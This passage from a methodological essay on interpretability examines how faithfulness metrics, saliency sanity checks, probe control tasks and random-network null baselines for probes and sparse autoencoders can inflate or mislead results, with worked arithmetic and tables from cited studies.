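These make 18 combinations. The researchers compared three explanation methods: Saliency, here a plain gradient method; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output back through the layers; and KernelSHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution from many altered copies of the image.

Changing only the replacement sometimes changed which method ranked first. On images of handwritten digits, where lower scores are better, Saliency came first with 20.23 when the replacement was random noise, ahead of KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With blurring instead, LRP came first with 19.31 and Saliency second with 22.96.

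They then automated the search, looking for the combination that maximised a chosen method's performance minus the summed performance of the other two. The table shows the results on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. Scores are comparable only within a row, and the best in each row is in bold.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
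| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Wickstrøm and colleagues' search could make any of the three methods come first on the X-rays. On two of the other datasets, FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency came first whichever method they tried to favor.

They also searched for the settings that gave each method its best score, and got much larger changes. LRP's score on the digits improved from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of this improvement probably comes from how the score is calculated. The scores are far above 1, so the researchers seem not to have divided the area by the number of steps. Clearing the 784 pixels of a digit image takes 28 steps in batches of 28 but only 14 in batches of 56, so doubling the batch size could halve the score without any change in the map. The changes in ranking are the stronger result, because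 all the methods in a comparison used the same settings.

To address this, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where lower is better. Three equally good methods would each average 0.33, so LRP and KernelSHAP lead only slightly. Saliency had ranked first on three of the four datasets under the starting settings, but it ranked last across all 18 combinations. Testing every combination takes much more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings to include.

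Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, list seven studies in which faithfulness metrics were also sensitive to choices such as the replacement value or the order of removal. One is a 2020 paper by Tomsett and colleagues on the unreliability of metrics for saliency maps.

### The arithmetic of choice

A team does not need to search on purpose to benefit from having many metrics. Suppose that a saliency method is useless, in that it ranks pixels no better than chance, and that each metric has a 5% chance of wrongly showing it to be better than a random ranking. If the team tries ten independent metrics, the chance that at least one favours the method is

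1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. A paper that reported only that metric would look the same as one that had tried a single metric and succeeded.

Real metrics are not independent. For example, deletion with grey pixels and deletion with black pixels will often agree. If all ten metrics always agreed, the chance of any false success would stay at 5%. If they partly agree, the chance will usually be between 5% and the figure for independent metrics. A common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. With ten independent metrics, each then has a threshold of 0.5%, and the chance of any false success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Readers can apply this correction only if the paper reports how many metrics the team tried.

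Researchers have many metrics to try. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of automatic measures for explanations, found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. It found no agreed standard for choosing among them.

### Metrics that arrive with a method

RISE is a useful test case because Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in the same paper as the method. To find out how important a pixel is, RISE darkens random parts of the image thousands of times and runs the network on each copy. The importance of pixel λ is the average output over the copies in which it stays visible:

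S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

Here I is the image, M is the random mask, f is the network's probability for the class, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. This quantity is close to what insertion measures, the probability of the class when only some pixels are visible, so RISE has an advantage on that metric.

The paper discloses most of what a reader would want to know. It explains that the researchers wanted an alternative to comparing maps with human-drawn boxes because a network might recognise a car partly by the road, and a map that correctly showed this would score lower. They applied the same settings to every method and also reported results on the pointing game, an existing metric that checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the human-drawn box.

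*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), a later comparison by other researchers, reports conflicting results for RISE on ImageNet under the two metrics. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, followed by XRAI at 0.40. On deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.044, well behind LRP and DeepLIFT, which both scored 0.014. Anyone who read only the insertion results would conclude that RISE was the best method on ImageNet. The results conflicted less on two collections of smaller images, where RISE was best or joint best on deletion.

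Two later papers had to choose between deletion and insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports deletion in the main text and puts insertion in an appendix, where RISE beats the new method on all four networks (0.546 to 0.370 on the first). It justifies this by saying that insertion is less common in the literature and tests the network on images close to an artificial starting point. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion, arguing that deletion's early steps stay near the original image. It adds that RISE does well on insertion because that metric suits spread-out maps, while its own method leads on deletion because that metric suits sharp ones.

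These are reasonable arguments, and the second paper gives readers the information they need to interpret the scores. But in *Making Sense of Dependence*, the preferred metric is the one that favours the new method, and readers of the 2021 paper who skip the appendix won't learn that an older method scores best on insertion. Neither fact is evidence about anyone's motives.

It would be more worrying if a paper reported that the standard metrics showed no advantage for its method and then introduced a new metric that did. No clear published example has been found, but such cases would be hard to recognise because a team that abandons a metric does not have to mention it.

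Sometimes researchers build the metric into the training. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains a classifier so that its explanations score better on insertion and deletion. This aim is explicit, but good scores on those two metrics then show mainly that the training worked, so evidence that the explanations are faithful has to come from a different test.

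A reader can look for several signs that the choice of metric deserves a closer look. All of them can have harmless causes.

| What a reader may notice | Possible harmless cause | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers on the task report a metric that this one omits | The metric does not suit this kind of explanation | The missing scores |
| Unfavourable scores appear only in an appendix | A page limit, or a stated objection to the metric | A sentence in the main text giving the result |
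| A cut-off or threshold has no stated value or reason | The field has a convention that the authors took for granted | Scores at several other values |
| The metric and the method come from the same paper | The older metrics have a known fault | Scores on the older metrics, and a test of the new one where the answer is known |

ROAR is a good example of how to change a metric. Hooker and colleagues found a fault in the deletion metric and measured it with the comparison between 0.5% and 63.53%. They tested both the old metric and its replacement on data with a known answer, reported both results, and described where the new one could fail. They used it to compare existing saliency methods and were not promoting a new one of their own.

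### Chosen examples

Examples depend on researchers' choices as much as metrics do. Even when nobody picks the examples by hand, these choices can affect explanations of neurons. Researchers often describe a neuron (a single unit inside a network) the same way they describe an SAE feature, from the passages on which it is most active. Finding those passages is automatic, but somebody has to choose the text to search.

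In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single neuron in the language model BERT seemed to encode one concept when they looked at the passages that activated it most in one dataset, and a different concept when they used another dataset. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to football scores, slightly less to song titles and weakly to many other things. Its top ten passages may then all be football scores in a collection of news reports, and all song titles in a collection of music reviews. Each set of examples looks consistent, so a researcher who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the neuron also responds to the other concept.

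One check is to run the search on several different datasets. It also helps to show passages on which the neuron is moderately or weakly active, chosen at random within each range, because the top ten may not be representative of the thousands of other passages where it is active.

### The claim that 90% of neurons have one main job

Findings like this one helped persuade many researchers to give up on single neurons and turn to SAEs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that they had given up too soon in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

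The figures come from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits". They depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as natural growth, but a stricter judge could count detecting the pair of letters and detecting the phrase as two jobs.

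Cammarata openly acknowledges all this, calling the essay a working hypothesis and the number a rough pointer, kept because early reviewers felt lost without a number. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but the models, the tools and the standard of judgement have all changed since then, so the difference between the two percentages is not a reliable measure of progress.

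Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more detailed tests. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many modules. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those modules raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had one role or were dominated by one, although the paper acknowledges that some are polysemantic, with several unrelated roles. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it.

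That accuracy is measured "vs random text", which makes the task fairly easy. A description that mentions the Titanic will separate passages about the Titanic from random ones, even if the neuron really responds to shipwrecks in general. Passages about other shipwrecks would be a harder test.

Results also depend on which model is tested. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study of twelve models, found that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept at a time, more so when the model uses fewer modules at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring the share of neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for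 each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had reported a share of 7.8% for a Qwen model. Using Goodfire's rule on the same model, inneratom-ai found a share of about 18% after counting an always-on module that Goodfire had left alone.

These results weaken the claim that neurons are sparse in general, but they do not test the 90% estimate, because each neuron could have a single clear function even if a model needs 286,000 of them for each token.

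Work published by Anthropic in November 2026 does not confirm the estimate, though it is sometimes mistaken for doing so. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work looked at what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Judging by inputs would give this neuron two unrelated jobs, although its output is the same in both prompts. The result also covers only concepts contributed at once, so a neuron that did one thing in legal documents and something unrelated in recipes would never be counted.

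Other evidence is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The AlexNet result is consistent with Cammarata's argument that early image models have messy neurons because of design faults that later models do not have.

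In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) raised the objection closest to the BERT result, asking which prompts and documents Goodfire had used. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, so an explanation should hold on text unlike the passages used to produce it. The writer suggested testing on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, strings known to make models malfunction, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. An average over mostly ordinary text could easily hide failures on such material. If it made up 1% of the test passages, a set of descriptions could be wrong about all of it and still reach 99% accuracy. The post contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions fail on this material.

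inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% estimate. For the result to count for or against Cammarata, the people labelling the neurons will need a definition of "one main job", and a choice of texts, that they fix before they see any activations.

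## Testing the method on random networks and random features

A high score may not be evidence of learning, even if a team reports every metric it tried and chooses its examples fairly. Text and images have plenty of structure of their own, and the activations of a network with random weights preserve much of it. Researchers can mistake this structure for something the network learned in training. A null baseline, which applies the same method to a random network or random features, shows how much of the score comes from this structure.

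A score s supports the claim that a network has learned something by the factor

P(s | it has learned it) / P(s | it has learned nothing)

Suppose a method scores 0.9 on a trained network. If it also scores about 0.9 on networks with random weights, the result is almost no evidence. If random networks average 0.6 and rarely reach 0.7, the same 0.9 is strong evidence.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

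In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to image classifiers in two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency map for the same image after each step. For the classifier Inception v3, this took 17 steps and left no learned weights. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

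The weight test separated methods that look much alike on paper.

| Method | Calculation | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a tiny change to each pixel changes the class score | Changed |
| GradCAM | The last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their gradients | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Hardly changed |
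| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values | Looked similar, but with positive and negative values scrambled |

For the methods in the last row, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the map's values, but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept them. In the label test, maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit. This happens because the methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Where a pixel is zero, as in a digit's black background, the product is zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit's shape appears in the map of any network. An analyst could easily accept such a map from a network that had memorised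 wrong labels.

Guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the resemblance to convolution, which slides a small filter over an image. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. Their activity is similar across a plain patch of sky but varies at the edge of a wing, so even a random filter produces outlines. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS thought that the maps were only somewhat similar to edges and that the differences might reflect the model. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, even in a corner where GradCAM was zero. Guided GradCAM is the product of the other two maps, so it should have been zero there too. If that was a mistake, the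 Guided GradCAM result was not evidence independent of the guided backpropagation result.

### Replies to the saliency tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images influenced the outcome. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network highlights the digit. A map of a random network may well do the same, in which case the two maps agree even if the method works correctly.

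They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, the classes were split into two groups, and each image combined a photograph from each group, such as an espresso and a baboon. The network had to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. It also passed on two other tasks, in which the network had to tell whether the lower half of a digit was missing or identify a shape added beside a digit.

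These results refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network's weights. They are less helpful for an ordinary photo classifier, where the guided backpropagation map may still look much the same before and after training. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that their version of the test may be too weak to rank methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed it. They also rely on example maps, the kind of visual evidence that Adebayo and colleagues warned about.

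*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from conflicting results on two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on a test that randomises the network's weights, but clearly beat the gradient methods on a test that covers parts of the image with blurred patches and measures the effect on the prediction. The paper identifies two reasons why a good method might fail the weight-randomisation test.

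One is the order of randomisation. Working down from the output leaves the lower layers intact until the end, so the network at an intermediate step has the form

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part that is still trained and g is the randomised part. If φ does not respond to some pixel, then f cannot respond to it either, whatever g does, and a faithful map should keep marking that pixel as irrelevant. In their example, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after they randomised the upper layers of the classifier VGG-16. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, change even less. Randomising one layer of ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so the explanation should have stayed similar too. This objection applies to the intermediate steps. It does not explain why guided backpropagation maps hardly changed at the last step, when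 Inception v3 had no trained layers left.

The other reason is the similarity measure. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the second factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is about 0.01 when both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.001. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a map of pure noise, generated without using the network, would get an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in many networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradients pass.

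The original study shows a sign of the same problem. Measured by SSIM, GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps stayed about equally similar to their originals, yet Adebayo and colleagues passed GradCAM and failed guided backpropagation. Results may also depend on how researchers draw the random weights. Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with two distributions, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) cautions that the rise it found in one error measure depends on the randomisation technique.

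So a map that hardly changes after complete randomisation needs an explanation, which is sometimes that the correct map would look the same. A change in the map doesn't show that the method works, because a map of pure noise would change too. The test can be used to screen methods, but ranking them by how much their maps change would put the noisiest first.

### Control tasks for probes

With a probe, there is another place where learning can happen. Researchers train the probe itself, on labels that they supply, so a high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned from those labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, researchers make a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping it fixed. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective. No network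 can have learned these labels in training, so the probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both label 95% of words correctly. On the control task, the smaller probe scores 65%, a selectivity of 30 points, and the larger one scores 92%, a selectivity of 3 points. The larger probe can learn almost any labelling from the identity of the words, so its 95% is much weaker evidence about the network.

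Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can recover properties that a network only inherits from its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token. For example, the embeddings of "loved" and "loves" differ, and a film review classifier may carry that difference through all its layers. A probe could then read the verb's tense from the top layer even if tense never affects the classifier's output.

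### A random network that seems to detect sentiment

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested a very large number of places without correcting for multiple comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a copy of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. It averages the activations over the words of each sentence, then tests every principal component of every layer for a correlation with the sentiment label. Some of these correlations have a p-value below 0.05, although the network was never trained.

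With 300 sentences, a correlation of only about 0.11 reaches that threshold. If there were 600 combinations of layer and component, about 30 would reach it by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would roughly double the correlation required. The paper deliberately omits this correction to show what a careless analysis produces, and does not expect the individual correlations to pass the stricter threshold.

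No such correction removes the effect in the larger experiment mentioned earlier, in which no layer of the trained BERT stood out from 100 random copies. The probes in that experiment were trained on 1,000 sentences and beat random guessing by a wide margin on both the trained model and the copies. This is probably because a random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and an average over the sentence keeps a trace of which words were in it. The probe can then learn from the labels which traces go with positive reviews, so its knowledge of sentiment comes from the people who labelled the reviews.

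To separate the two sources, researchers can compare the trained network with B random ones:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record its score.
2. Give the same architecture new random weights, run the whole method again, including any training of probes, and record the score. Repeat this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1), where k is the number of random networks that scored at least as high as the trained one.

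With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when none of them does as well as the trained network. With 20 random networks, that is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is below 0.05 only if the trained network beats all of them. If one random network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the minimum is about 0.01. A paper that tests 12 layers and divides its 0.05 threshold by 12 needs at least 239 random networks. Researchers have developed related tests for circuits.

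If a layer of BERT missed the 5% threshold, at least five of the 100 random copies matched or beat it. The accuracy of these probes, on this many sentences, therefore cannot show what BERT learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers.

Two further experiments had more positive results. For parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT did better than the random copies. The other layers also contained the information, but much of it was already available from the words themselves. For geography, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained embeddings but had random weights elsewhere. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about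 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Comparing the trained layers only with random guessing would have credited them with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

Different null baselines answer different questions, so a paper that reports one should explain why it suits the claim.

| Null baseline | Question it answers |
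|---|---|
| Shuffled labels for the probe | Could a probe get this score on these examples by luck or overfitting? |
| Control task | Could the probe have memorised a label for each word? |
| Random weights throughout | Does the score exceed what the input and the architecture provide? |
| Trained embeddings with random layers above | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons, or only on information spread over the whole layer? |
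| An early checkpoint from training | Had the property already appeared by that stage? |

Most of these tests take little compute. Shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the network. Randomising weights takes seconds, but researchers must then rerun the method on each copy, which is much easier for a probe than for an SAE with 100,000 features.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

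Heap and colleagues did run the comparison for SAEs, on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a copy with all weights replaced by random values of the same average size and spread
- a copy with random weights but the original embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
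- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Loss recovered is an exception, because a random model predicts text so badly that there is no performance to recover. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

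The control shows that the scores depend on a token having the same embedding each time it appears. In the other versions it does, so even a random network gives the token a recognisable pattern of activations. An SAE can devote a feature to that pattern, and a feature that is active on one word is easy to describe. The control uses fresh noise for each token, so there is no such pattern to find. In a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The language model instead described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so a fairly good average score can include some poor descriptions.

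To measure the difference between such features and more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues calculated each feature's token entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t, taken over the passages where it is most active. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The control had high entropy and poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature for eight spellings of one name would also score 3 bits, but it picked up a difference that the average interpretability score missed.

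Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study found that automated interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. A 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The first result fits the wider gap in small models. For the second, Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language. A rare word is often a meaningful concept, whereas a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once) depends on the position of several pieces and does not correspond to any one token. If this is right, a random network will do well on concepts that can be read off a single token, and the null baseline matters most for those features.

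Heap and colleagues' result concerns averages over features, and they do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing of interest. A paper about one particular feature could answer this result by showing that no SAE on a random copy of the model contains a comparable feature.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

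z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder takes the model's activations x and determines which features are active and how strongly (z), with f keeping most of them at zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The researchers built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
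- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move in training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The encoder again learns as usual.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The first two were explained variance and an automated interpretability score, measured as detection accuracy. For the third, probing, they picked the single feature that best separated, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified new reviews. For the fourth, editing, they transferred features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

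The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the figures come from different baselines. The table gives these figures for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 (0.88 in the main text) | Soft-frozen decoder |
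| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

Taking the best baseline for each measure is fair if the conclusion is about the measure. When an SAE with random directions scores 0.69 on probing, a trained SAE's score of 0.72 does not establish that its directions are meaningful. Using only the best baselines would not fairly support the claim that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues do not claim this. For each measure, they made 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and individual baselines, over two models and three layers, with three random seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With so few seeds, the remaining comparisons are only weak evidence that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally well.

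Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was free to learn in both baselines that supplied those figures. Their success therefore shows that an SAE can score well on these measures without well-chosen directions, but not that it can do so without learning anything. The frozen encoder is a closer test of that, and it did worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. These scores are still respectable for random weights. With 73,728 features, a few are likely to line up with any given concept by chance, especially when the activations come from a trained model.

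The editing scores need a similar adjustment. Each score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than no edit. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so it means little that the baselines came close to them there.

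### How random is a direction at cosine 0.8?

Much of the argument depends on the soft-frozen decoder, and therefore on its directions still being close to random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ that an arbitrary feature of the model has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting points. They conclude that the SAE must be performing well by combining nearly fixed random directions.

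The calculation is correct, but it only rules out a close match. A direction d of length 1 that has cosine 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction perpendicular to r, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's activations, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so u can point almost exactly at the feature, and d then has a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The limit of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, which is enough to make a direction about 29 times better aligned with a feature than chance would.

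Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and their results help test this objection. The last row is for the frozen decoder, with starting directions drawn in the same way.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest possible learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
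| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing scores fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. The bigger change comes when the learned part then goes from 0.31 to zero. Explained variance drops by 0.26, and the editing score falls most of the way to the score for no edit. Both evidently depend heavily on a small learned part. The probing score hardly changes, as expected of a measure that depends mainly on the encoder.

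So an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder is better described as a constrained SAE than as a random one. Its results still show that an SAE can score well on the standard measures when its decoder directions have a large random component, which is a problem for anyone who reads a decoder direction as the model's own representation of a concept. Researchers could test whether the learned parts are meaningful by removing the random component from each direction and checking whether SAEs with different random starts learned the same remainders.

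### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence from artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so these settings matched the data. They counted a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8.

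When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage over the frozen baselines, so its success may be specific to this kind of data. The artificial directions also occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text. However, three of the designs again recovered features poorly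 on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

The 7% to 9% figure weights every direction equally, however rare. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of occurrences in the data. An SAE that found only those would describe more than half of what was active at a typical moment and miss nearly everything rare. That might be acceptable for summarising ordinary text, but it would be a serious failing in a search for a behaviour that a model shows once in 100,000 prompts, and a reader could not detect the missing directions from the explained variance of 71%.

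## Comparing the method with simpler ones

A method can beat every null baseline and still be of no practical use. Someone who has to flag harmful requests to a chatbot needs to know whether the method works better than what they would otherwise use. A fair comparison gives both methods the same data and the same amount of tuning.

### Choosing a competing baseline

The right simpler method to compare against depends on the task. A practitioner could find texts about baseball by fitting a logistic regression to a model's activations, counting words, or asking a language model. Most people who want a model to write about baseball would ask for that in the prompt.

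Readers can often spot a weak baseline in the methods section. The new method may use every word of a text while the baseline uses only the last one, or the authors may have tried twenty settings for their own method and one for the baseline. Sometimes they copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper that used different data.

Picking the winner by test score can also make new methods appear to help when they don't. Suppose a researcher has five baselines and adds six new probes that are exactly as good, and luck moves each test score independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best of five scores will be 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of eleven will be 1.59 above it. If the researcher reports the best test score each time, the new probes will appear to add about 0.008. The researcher can avoid this by picking the winner on separate validation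 data and reporting only that method's test score.

### Sparse autoencoder probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* around this remedy. They reasoned that if SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should work better than an ordinary probe when data are scarce or unreliable. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran most experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

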